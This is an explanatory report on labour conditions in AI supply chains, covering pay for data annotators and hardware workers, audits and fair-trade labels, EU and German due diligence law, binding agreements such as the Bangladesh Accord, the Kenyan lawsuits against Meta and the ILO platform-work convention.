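
Fairphone, a small Dutch phone company, worked with the Chinese assembler of its Fairphone 3, launched in 2019, to calculate how far factory wages fell short of a living wage. It then paid a bonus of about €1.50 a phone towards the difference. The money went to production workers across the factory, including those who mostly built phones for other brands. These workers numbered in the hundreds or low thousands, far fewer than at Zhengzhou.

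At that rate, a buyer of 100,000 phones a year would contribute €150,000. Shared among 1,000 workers, this comes to €150 each, or €12.50 a month. The bonus is small because Fairphone was only one of the factory's customers and paid its share. But an auditor can easily check it by comparing the number of phones shipped with the bonuses on the payslips, and workers can receive it without waiting for their employer to agree to a raise.

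### From one factory to a whole server

A good RBA report on a server's assembly plant can show that, on the days of the visit, exits were unlocked, migrants held their own passports, and the sampled workers' records listed certain hours and wages. Someone who wants to know how the workers who tested the server were treated needs this report, because a smelter audit can't establish these things.

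The makers of circuit boards, cables, plastic parts and capacitors come between the smelter and the assembly plant in the supply chain. RBA members must at least require their direct suppliers to acknowledge and implement the code, but this falls far short of auditing all of them. The unpaid Bangladeshis in Malaysia worked at this middle level.

Even auditing every factory involved wouldn't support a claim about a whole server. In the earlier example, where audits caught 80% of abusive workplaces, a workplace that passed had an 8% chance of being abusive. If a server's parts came from 20 such factories, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one factory was abusive would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%.

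## Who would pay for a fair AI label?

Auditing the factories and offices behind an AI product costs money, and paying the workers there better usually costs much more. Companies will pay for this only if shoppers, business customers, investors or governments reward them. Shoppers favour fair trade coffee, at least when it costs no more than other coffee. A large AI developer could easily afford to pay its annotators better, but few of its customers ask about annotators' pay. The European law most likely to make customers ask now covers far fewer companies than planned.

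### Coffee labels in 26 shops

In a 2006 survey, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would actually pay, because saying yes makes them look good and costs them nothing.

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), measured what people bought in two experiments at 26 shops of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. In the first experiment, half the shops put a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks, while the other half used a placebo label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand. Then the shops swapped. The researchers used a placebo because a bright new sticker might raise sales whatever its message.

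The second experiment compared four weeks at the usual price with four weeks in which the shops charged $1 a pound more for both coffees. The coffees had a Fair Trade label in both periods, and in the higher-price weeks the label linked the increase to Fair Trade.

| | French Roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales with the label, at the usual price | +8% | +13% |
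| Change in sales after the $1 price rise | +2% (too small to tell from zero) | −30% |

Some customers would apparently pay 8% more for a Fair Trade French Roast, but the result is imprecise, and a fall in sales of around 13% would also fit the data. Other customers apparently wouldn't pay 9% more for a Fair Trade blend, and many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee at $10.99.

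Before the experiment, the chain had not charged extra for these two coffees. Hainmueller and colleagues note that most large American coffee retailers did the same, presumably paying for certification themselves. The label was therefore worth more to them for winning customers than for raising prices.

### Few AI users see a package

The coffee result may not transfer to AI. A shopper who chooses the labelled bin gives up very little, because the next bin holds much the same coffee at a similar price, but someone who chooses an AI model for its label may have to accept worse answers or a higher price. Many people also use chatbots for free, and others use a model inside a bank's app or a search engine without knowing who made it.

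It is also unclear what the label would be attached to. A bag of coffee comes from one harvest, but an AI model can draw on work from many labelling projects, and developers can reuse the labelled data in later models. If only one of ten projects met the standard, a label on the chatbot would mislead people, but they would not see a label on the project itself.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people will pay more for AI made by better-treated workers. The nearest evidence comes from Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), who found that users overpaid for a privacy label on AI. This suggests that people notice labels on AI and may misjudge what they are worth. But a privacy label protects the buyer, so demand could be much weaker for a labour label that protects strangers.

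Much of the money in AI comes from companies. A company can ask a developer for documents and refuse to sign a contract without them, so one large customer could achieve more than thousands of shoppers. But the company's own customers can't see the annotators either, so it needs some other reason to ask.

AI developers might pay for a fair AI label to get better data. *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a commentary published by an Oxford research institute, argues that developers have an economic incentive to improve pay and instructions, because more accurate data labels can improve AI systems. A group of American legislators made a similar argument in a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, which cited an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk.

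The argument is sound, but it gives a developer a reason to raise pay only until the data labels stop improving. For simple tasks, that could happen well below a living wage. A developer who cares only about accuracy can also measure it directly and doesn't need a certificate.

### What a 30% raise would cost

Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya in 2025 was about $238. If a client paid for a 30% raise for 1,000 annotators earning that salary, each would get another $71.40 a month. The raises would cost the client about $860,000 a year before taxes and overheads, or about $1.1 million if those added 25%.

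For comparison, Meta, a former client of Sama, told investors in January 2026 that it expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Even the lower figure works out to about $860,000 every four minutes, though the money goes mainly on data centres and other infrastructure, not on labelling.

The price of the labelling is a more useful comparison. If an annotator works 180 hours a month, the raise costs about 40 cents an hour, or roughly 3% of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama in 2021.

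A developer would therefore need a small increase in sales to recover the money. Suppose it sells $1 billion of AI services a year and keeps half of any additional revenue after running costs. It would need another $1.7 million in sales, an increase of 0.17%. With 20,000 annotators, the raise would cost about $17 million and require a 3.4% increase in sales. Both increases are smaller than the roughly 10% gain from the coffee label, but nobody knows whether an AI label would have even a fraction of that effect.

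These figures cover only a modest raise for people who label data. They leave out unpaid waiting time, severance pay and the hardware supply chain, any of which could cost more.

### Why outsourcing firms would still resist

A cost that hardly matters to the developer can wipe out its supplier's profit. Suppose an outsourcing firm charges $5 an hour for an annotator's work and keeps 25 cents as profit. If it pays for the 40-cent raise itself, it loses 15 cents on every hour. If it passes the raise on, its price rises to $5.40, 8% more than a rival charges for the same accuracy.

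Short contracts make this worse, because the firm has to raise wages now in the hope of winning orders later and can't easily cut wages if the client leaves. Appen lost about 30% of its revenue when Google ended its contract with the company. A manager who has seen this happen has good reason to wait until a client commits to paying more.

The developer can solve much of this problem by stating a minimum wage for annotators in its invitation to bid. Every bidder then faces the same labour cost, and a firm that already pays well no longer loses because of its wages. The developer still has to check that the winner pays what it promised, and a certificate could help with that.

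### Codes that buyers write for themselves

Some developers have accepted the principle. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, published guidelines in 2022 for buyers of "data enrichment", its term for labelling and similar work. It asks them to do five things:

- choose a suitable payment model and pay everyone above the local living wage
- run a pilot before launching a project
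- choose workers who suit the task
- give them tested instructions or training
- set up regular ways for workers and the developer to communicate

The pilot could improve pay by showing how long a task really takes. If a developer guessed three minutes for a task that takes six, workers would earn half the intended wage even though the developer followed its own policy.

The Partnership on AI worked with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to put the guidelines into practice, so a large developer can evidently use them. But the guidelines don't require an independent auditor to interview workers or compare invoices with payslips. A developer that says it follows them is making a first-party claim, much like labelling companies did when they called themselves ethical. The guidelines would be more useful as terms in a supplier's contract, with Fairwork or another assessor checking compliance.

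### Public buyers and investors

Governments also buy AI, and they can ask for fair conditions whether or not consumers do. The legal precedent in Europe is a case about Max Havelaar, the original fair trade label. The Dutch province of North Holland wanted coffee with that label for its vending machines, and the European Commission took the Netherlands to court. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a public body could favour fair trade products, but had to spell out the criteria and couldn't insist on one particular label.

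Under EU procurement rules adopted in 2014, a public buyer may require a specific label if its criteria concern the thing being bought, but it must accept equivalent labels. A ministry could therefore require a living wage for the annotators who labelled data for the chatbot it is buying. It would have more trouble requiring B Corp status, because it covers a company's overall conduct. A Fairwork certificate for a defined project would fit the rules better, but only if the project had contributed to that chatbot.

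Electronics Watch shows how public bodies can share the cost of monitoring. A similar group for AI could write standard contract terms and pay local organisations to gather evidence from annotators. Its members might be the most promising source of early demand, since a few dozen universities and city councils could begin without a new law. However, they are small customers for a large developer, which might rather lose them than let outsiders inspect its suppliers' records.

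Investors have a weaker reason to ask for a label. An $860,000 wage bill barely affects a large developer's value, so investors are more likely to worry about lawsuits, scandals or losing a supplier mid-project. They will also get less of the information they need, because the European Union's revised reporting rules require only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover to report on matters such as conditions in their supply chains.

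When such a company collects information for its report, suppliers with up to 1,000 employees can refuse to provide more than a voluntary standard specifies. Humans in the Loop and Tinkogroup appear small enough to refuse, but Sama was too big in 2025. A certificate could give investors some of the missing information, but only if the certifier published its assessors' findings.

### The EU's due diligence directive

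A due diligence law requires companies to find and address human rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU adopted one in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, for companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Before any company had to comply, the EU narrowed it. According to the European Parliament, the revision took effect on 18 March 2026 and limits the law to two groups:

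- EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover
- companies from elsewhere with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU

Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. Younger developers will be covered only if their European sales are large enough. Most outsourcing firms are too small to be covered, but their clients may have to examine them.

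The directive seems to cover data work, although it doesn't mention it specifically. It applies to suppliers' activities that contribute to developing a product or service, and labelling data for a model is a clear example. The rights it protects include a living wage for employees and a living income for self-employed people, so a self-employed annotator working from home should also be protected.

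Suppose a large European carmaker buys labelled street photographs from a firm with 3,000 annotators. Under the revised directive, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for the general areas where abuse is most likely and most severe, using information it can reasonably get, which usually means without questioning suppliers.
2. If data labelling is one of those areas, it investigates further. Because this supplier has fewer than 5,000 employees, the carmaker should ask it only for facts that it can't reasonably get elsewhere.
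3. If several areas are equally risky, it may start with its direct suppliers.
4. It takes steps to prevent or end the abuses it finds, starting with the worst. It suspends a supplier only as a last resort.

The second step could create demand for certificates. The directive now explicitly allows companies to get information from industry schemes and from schemes they run jointly with other groups. A published assessment of the labelling firm would save the carmaker from sending a questionnaire and the firm from answering dozens.

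The third step is worse for people hired through subcontractors, because the carmaker could examine the labelling firm's office first and leave home workers for later. The law also doesn't penalise a company for missing an abuse if it took appropriate steps to look, so a company can comply even if its search doesn't lead to decent conditions.

Member states must cap fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Even a 3% yearly chance of a €30 million fine would justify spending about €900,000 a year to avoid it, roughly the cost of the raise in the earlier example. But a company can be fined for failing to investigate or act, not simply because a supplier's wages are low, so spending the €900,000 on audits and lawyers might protect it as well as funding the raise would.

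The rules could still change. García Esteban (2026) writes in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* that the EU has promised the United States not to let the directive unduly restrict transatlantic trade. García Esteban also writes that new Chinese rules limit the supply chain information companies need to comply with the directive. The Chinese rules could be a serious obstacle for AI hardware, since Chinese factories make many of its parts. Trade agreements add little pressure, and the EU's agreement with Kenya, where many annotators work, is among those that don't allow trade sanctions for serious breaches of labour commitments.

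### The EU's ban on products of forced labour

A separate EU regulation bans products made with forced labour at any stage. It is due to apply from December 2027 to companies of any size, and covers imports, exports and goods made inside the EU. Investigators have to prove forced labour before they can order a company to withdraw the product.

The regulation applies to products and not to services, so a server is clearly covered. If investigators proved that a factory had used debt and confiscated passports to force migrants to make a server's circuit boards, a good audit report wouldn't make the server legal. The regulation probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use over the internet. Software that a company sells as a finished item is a harder case, and no court has ruled on it.

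Most of the problems Fairwork found in data work, such as low pay and short contracts, aren't forced labour. The ban therefore gives hardware makers a much stronger reason to investigate recruitment fees than it gives developers to raise annotators' wages.

### Germany's law in December 2026

Germany has had a supply chain act since 2023. It applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany and covers services as well as goods, so a German carmaker of that size already has to consider the people who label its photographs. It must check direct suppliers regularly, but usually has to investigate those further down the chain only when it has specific evidence of abuse. The act relies on local law for pay standards, including the minimum wage, and doesn't require a living wage.

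The act remains in force, but the government enforces it weakly. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in August 2026 that the supervisory authority's supply chain department had filled 83 of its 101 planned posts, and that only 38 of those posts were for supply chain checks. Grabosch (2026) estimates that the act covers 4,800 to 5,200 companies, which is about 130 for each of those 38 posts.

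A German government bill would abolish companies' annual supply chain reports and limit fines to severe violations, according to DIHK's *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*. The responsible authority has already stopped reviewing the reports. Parliament debated the bill in January 2026 but hadn't voted on it by August.

The larger change would come from copying the EU thresholds, which the governing parties agreed to do in July. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) puts the number of companies still covered at 150, while Grabosch's estimate that about 95% would drop out implies roughly 250. In his legal opinion, Grabosch also discusses the principle that lawmakers may weaken existing human rights protections only under narrow conditions. However, the revised EU directive lets countries adjust the scope of their existing laws to match it, which makes the new thresholds harder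 to challenge in court.

The latest sign of progress is a 10 November campaign appeal in *JETZT* to readers to write to the justice minister, because her ministry is deciding when companies should be liable (Otten, 2026).

### Would a certificate protect the company?

None of the three laws automatically protects a company that holds a certificate.

| Law | Companies covered | Does it reach data work? | What a certificate does |
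|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | Very large companies, including foreign ones with large EU sales | Apparently, as part of developing a product or service | Provides information; its weight in a damages case depends on national law |
| EU forced-labour ban, due from December 2027 | Any company that sells products in the EU or exports them from it | Probably not, if the AI is an online service | May help show that the company looked for abuse, but doesn't make a banned product legal |
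| German supply chain act, in force | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes, mainly at direct suppliers | May support a risk analysis, but doesn't exempt the company |

Under the original EU directive, a company could be liable for damages even if it had used independent third-party verification. The 2026 revision removed member states' duty to create civil liability under the directive, but they must still ensure that victims get full compensation where national law holds a company liable. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that countries should provide for civil liability anyway. If they don't, an underpaid annotator may have no claim against her employer's client, even if the client broke its due diligence duties.

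### Evidence or excuse

Supporters of certification say these laws make it necessary, because a company with thousands of suppliers can't investigate them all itself, and a small outsourcing firm can't host a separate audit for every client. The argument is strongest for small suppliers, because under the revised directive clients are supposed to look for other evidence before questioning them. But these are only reasons for companies to share information, and a union's report or a database of wages could also serve that purpose.

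Critics worry that companies will buy the certificate and stop checking. This already happens with minerals, as when Samsung answered Global Witness's concerns about a smelter by citing its industry audit.

How much companies rely on certificates will depend heavily on liability. In the earlier example where audits caught 40% of abusive workplaces, a workplace that passed still had a 20% chance of being abusive. If the certificate protected the client from every claim, the client would face no legal risk from that workplace, but the risk to workers would stay the same. The client would then do best to hire the cheapest auditor whose certificate the law accepted. If the client remained liable for abuse it should have found, it would have a reason to pay for stricter audits and investigate complaints between them.

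The EU could therefore encourage companies to use certificates as evidence without accepting them as a defence. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on due diligence by July 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) reports that the group filed a submission on the directive in July. The Commission could specify in its guidelines that a certificate counts only for the sites, workers and dates it covers, and only if the company has read the full report. A developer with ten labelling projects, one of them certified, would still have to look at the other nine.

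## What do binding agreements, unions and law do that a label cannot?

Legal liability matters even more to workers than to investors or customers, because a certificate gives workers no rights they can enforce. Suppose a certified outsourcing firm owes an annotator $600 in overtime. The certifier can tell the firm to pay and withdraw the certificate if it refuses, but it can't force the firm to pay her. If the firm or its client has a legal duty to pay her, a court can order the payment and seize the money if the company ignores the order.

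Binding agreements have made clothing factories in Bangladesh much safer and raised pickers' pay on Florida's tomato farms. Data workers have no agreement like these. In Kenya they have formed a union and sued Meta, but more than four years after the first lawsuit, the courts don't appear to have decided whether Meta owes them anything.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its five clothing factories. Social auditors had visited at least two of the factories, but their audits didn't cover whether the building was sound. The government also had few inspectors. According to Human Rights Watch, 18 of them covered an estimated 100,000 factories in Dhaka district in 2012.

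Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and their Bangladeshi members. It worked like this:

1. Each brand disclosed the factories it used and paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much it bought, towards a staff of independent inspectors.
2. Engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety, and the Accord published their findings with deadlines for repairs.
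3. The brands had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.
4. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand that had signed.
5. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

More than 200 brands eventually signed, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories with about two million workers. Inspectors found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,106 factories. By mid-2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though fewer than 200 factories had fixed all of theirs.

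The unions used the last step against two brands in 2016. Both settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories. A certifier could have expelled that brand but couldn't have made it pay.

The Accord covered safety and did little for wages. Mark Anner, an American labour scholar, found that the prices buyers paid Bangladeshi factories fell by 13% in the years after the collapse. Brands could therefore keep their safety promises while leaving factories less money for pay. In 2023, more than ten years after the fire at Ali Enterprises, the brands and unions extended the model to Pakistan.

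### The Fair Food Program

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, an organisation of Florida farmworkers, used binding contracts to raise pay as well. It began a boycott of Taco Bell in 2001. After a decade of such campaigns, it had signed up enough buyers to start the Fair Food Program across most of the state's tomato industry. McDonald's was an early member, and Walmart joined in 2014.

The buyers pay roughly an extra cent per pound, which the farms pass on to pickers with their wages. The buyers also promise to stop buying from any farm the program suspends. During paid hours on the farm, the coalition's members teach pickers their rights. Pickers can call a complaint line that investigators answer day and night, and the code forbids farms from punishing them for calling. Auditors interview at least half of the workers present, a far larger share than in most social audits.

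The program reports that its investigators resolved about half of complaints within two weeks and nearly 80% within a month, while FLOCERT can take nine months to settle the findings of one audit. Buyers paid more than $30 million extra in the first decade.

The extra cent a pound matters because pickers traditionally earned only about 50 cents for a 32-pound bucket. Paid on the whole bucket, it would add 32 cents, or 64%. If participating buyers took only a quarter of the farm's crop, the rise would be 8 cents, or 16%. As with the Fairtrade Premium, workers gain in proportion to how much participating buyers order.

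The table compares the two agreements with a certificate and with ordinary employment law.

| | Who has made a promise or has a duty | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace certificate | The employer | The certifier | The certificate |
| Bangladesh Accord | The brands | Unions, through arbitration | Payment by the brand; a factory can lose every signatory's orders |
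| Fair Food Program | The buyers and the farms | The coalition, through its contracts, and the program's monitors | A farm can lose every participating buyer |
| Employment law | The employer, and sometimes its client | Workers in court, and state inspectors | Back pay, damages or fines |

### Do AI developers have this much power?

Both agreements worked because suppliers could not risk losing the buyers who had signed. AI developers have at least as much power over outsourcing firms, as Sama showed when it made staff redundant after losing Meta as a client.

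The brands in Bangladesh signed after a disaster embarrassed them in front of their customers, and the tomato buyers signed after years of boycotts. Few people who use a chatbot know that annotators exist, so developers have faced much less pressure. Developers also keep their suppliers secret, which would make a similar agreement hard to enforce, since the Accord could send engineers only to factories that the brands had named.

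Data work can also move to another country much more easily than tomato growing can. An agreement that covered only Kenya would give a developer a reason to send its next order to Uganda, so it would have to cover the developer's orders in every country.

The agreement would also need to cover what happens when the developer stops using a supplier. The brands that signed the Accord promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years. A developer could promise to give notice and pay into a severance fund. If it paid in 25 cents for each hour of labelling, a full-time annotator working 180 hours a month would build up $540 in a year, more than two months' pay at Sama's lowest salary in Kenya.

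Developers have less power over the hardware supply chain, because several companies stand between them and a mine. But eight smelters processed most of Rwanda's coltan, so large buyers could jointly pressure them.

### Did higher wages cost jobs in Indonesia?

Companies often warn that higher standards will cost workers their jobs. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse tested this claim in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) with Indonesian factory data from the 1990s, when activists were campaigning against Nike and other brands over conditions at their suppliers. They compared wages and employment before and after the campaigns began, at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and districts and at other plants.

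Real wages at the targeted plants rose roughly 10–20% more than elsewhere. Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs overall. However, profits and investment fell, and smaller targeted plants became more likely to close.

This is good evidence against the claim that pressure on brands must destroy large numbers of jobs. Some workers may still have lost their jobs, since those whose small factories closed may not have found work at larger ones. An earlier version of the paper found that Indonesia's steep increase in the legal minimum wage over the same period reduced employment of unskilled workers. Pressure on rich buyers may therefore be safer for jobs than imposing a large cost on every employer.

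Annotators might be at greater risk of losing work after a raise than Indonesian shoemakers, because a developer can move an order without building a factory. But a raise that adds only about 3% to the developer's bill gives it little reason to move.

### Data workers organise

In May 2023, more than 150 content moderators working on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed the African Content Moderators Union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One of its founders, Richard Mathenge, had labelled data and led a team at Sama. In *Data Workers Organizing*, he calls for living wages, transparent pay and a role for unions in setting conditions.

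The Data Labelers Association recruits more widely, including among people who work from home. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler that he used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job as the human behind AI "sex bots". He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to the strictest non-disclosure agreements.

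Moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, with support from UNI, one of the federations behind the Accord. The alliance wants developers and platforms to require the same protections throughout their supply chains. Its demands include limits on exposure to disturbing material, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, and counselling that continues after a moderator leaves the job.

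Unlike an auditor, a union has members at work every day, and colleagues will tell them things they wouldn't tell a visitor. A union can also negotiate over problems that no standard anticipated, such as footage from smart glasses. But none of these groups is known to have a collective agreement with an AI developer, and joining a union can be risky. The moderators suing Meta say that Sama dismissed them for trying to organise and that Majorel, the next contractor, then refused to hire them, MyJoyOnline reports.

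### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. A larger group sued in March 2023, when Sama was ending its content moderation work and laying off its moderators. Their claims include forced labour, human trafficking, unfair dismissal and harm to their mental health. Business Today's *Complaint Accuses Meta of Underpaying Facebook Employees in Kenya* adds the claim that Kenyans earned about $2.20 an hour for work that paid $18 to $20 in Europe and the United States.

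Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and didn't employ the moderators, but the early rulings went against it. In June 2023, a judge provisionally called Meta the moderators' primary employer and put the redundancies on hold, according to Mwananchi. Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators, said in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that the ruling was probably the first of its kind in the world.

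The order helped the moderators less than it was meant to. JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023) reports that the moderators said they had not been paid and asked the court to punish Meta, but that a judge found in December 2023 that Meta was not in contempt. Settlement talks had collapsed that October. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

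The case has moved slowly since. The court postponed rulings due in February 2026, according to allAfrica. In April it ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama and the safety authorities to appear for cross-examination. *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026) reports that the larger case involves 187 moderators and that the ruling cleared the way for a full hearing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described an ongoing legal fight in mid-November.

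Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a later suit seeking damages that work out at 120 million shillings, or over $900,000, for each moderator, though a court could award far less. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar case, but more than 10,000 moderators were eligible, so many could expect only about $1,000.

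In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of spreading hatred during the war in Tigray. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), the High Court accepted the case because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. By that reasoning, a developer that hires Kenyans through a website and has no centre in Kenya would be harder to sue there.

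### The bill to protect clients

*Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took the problem to Kenya's president when the moderators sued. In December 2024, President William Ruto said of Sama, "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". According to KICTANet's *Kenya’s President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, Ruto also said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda.

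Kenyan law hadn't changed. The proposed change is in the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which Senator Aaron Cheruiyot introduced in November 2024. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the bill as regulating outsourcing firms, while Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* says it would give immunity to companies such as Meta and Google. Both descriptions seem fair, because the bill would make the outsourcing firm liable for employee claims and protect its client.

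Cheruiyot says Kenya needs the change to compete for investment and that its labour laws would still apply, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. His argument has some force, since Sama created jobs for people who had none. But Sama was selling its assets by November 2026, and a rule that made only Sama liable could leave its former workers unable to collect damages if the firm had no money.

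*How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that the bill was before the National Assembly in July 2026 and that union leaders wanted three of its clauses amended. Thirty-five tech workers have challenged the bill in the High Court, arguing that the Senate didn't let the public take part. The Senate has asked the court to dismiss their petition as premature.

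### The ILO's convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. A non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance was supposed to accompany it, but negotiators ran out of time, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

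The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work and applies to both employees and the self-employed, so it clearly includes a labeller who works from home for a platform such as Outlier. It is less clear whether it covers Sama's office staff. The treaty defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work, and an outsourcing firm whose managers assign shifts might not qualify.

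The table shows what a country that ratifies the treaty would have to do about some common problems in data work.

| Problem | Duty of a country that ratifies |
|---|---|
| An automated system closes an account or withholds pay | Require the platform to offer a review on request, with appropriate human involvement |
| A worker can't see the platform's records about her | Give her the right to request her personal data |
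| Pay is below the minimum wage | Ensure the minimum for employees; consider doing so for the self-employed |
| A middleman hires the workers | Decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the middleman |
| The contract says that foreign law applies | "Preferably" apply the law of the country where the work is done, with exceptions |

If Kenya ratified the treaty, it would have to apply it to people working in Kenya, even if the client was in California. But Kenya would have to make an American platform comply, and the treaty doesn't require other countries to help enforce a Kenyan judgment. The United States voted against the treaty and seems unlikely to ratify it.

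De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the treaty more generously, arguing that a platform can't use a contract clause to force workers into a distant court because another article guarantees them easy access to remedies. This reading is reasonable but not neutral, since De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. National courts may read "preferably" more narrowly.

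The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't bind anyone before mid-2027. Countries can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they explain why.

### When the law arrives late or not at all

Even a strong legal claim can fail if it is filed too late. A survivor of the Ali Enterprises fire and relatives of three of the dead sued the German retailer KiK in 2015. A court in Dortmund dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed. KiK had separately agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million in compensation, after negotiations involving unions and campaigners.

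A company can also leave a country before a court rules, as Remotasks left Kenya, and individual claims are often too small to justify pursuing the company abroad. A worker who is owed $60 by a platform won't hire a lawyer in California, so she needs a union or a public authority to combine her claim with hundreds of others.

State inspectors could enforce the law without each worker having to sue, but there are often too few of them, as in Dhaka before Rana Plaza. They may also know less about task queues than about fire safety. In the Kenyan case, the moderators dispute sworn statements from the safety authorities.

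Artisanal miners have the least to gain from binding agreements, unions and law. A miner at Rubaya usually has no employer to sue or bargain with. If his pit collapses, he could in theory make a claim against its owner. But as long as M23 stayed in control, he couldn't do that safely, and nobody could run a complaints line there.

### What a certificate could add

Certifiers could make these routes more effective by requiring things that workers can use later, the simplest of which is access for unions. They could require outsourcing firms to let organisers speak to staff during paid hours, as tomato farms in Florida do, and platforms with no office to send a union's message to every account. Fairwork's scores reward collective representation but don't require it.

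A certifier could also require the developer's contract with its supplier to give workers a direct claim against the developer for unpaid wages. Where the law allows such clauses, an annotator could then enforce part of the standard herself, and could still claim her wages from the developer if her employer went bankrupt.

Audits could also preserve evidence. Meta has told the Kenyan court that it played no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators dispute both claims. If an auditor had copied the contracts and activity logs while Sama was still doing the work, the court could have checked the claims against them. The certifier would have to keep these records for as long as workers can sue, and agree in advance to give them to a court. Otherwise it could withhold them, as RINA did with its audit report on Ali Enterprises.
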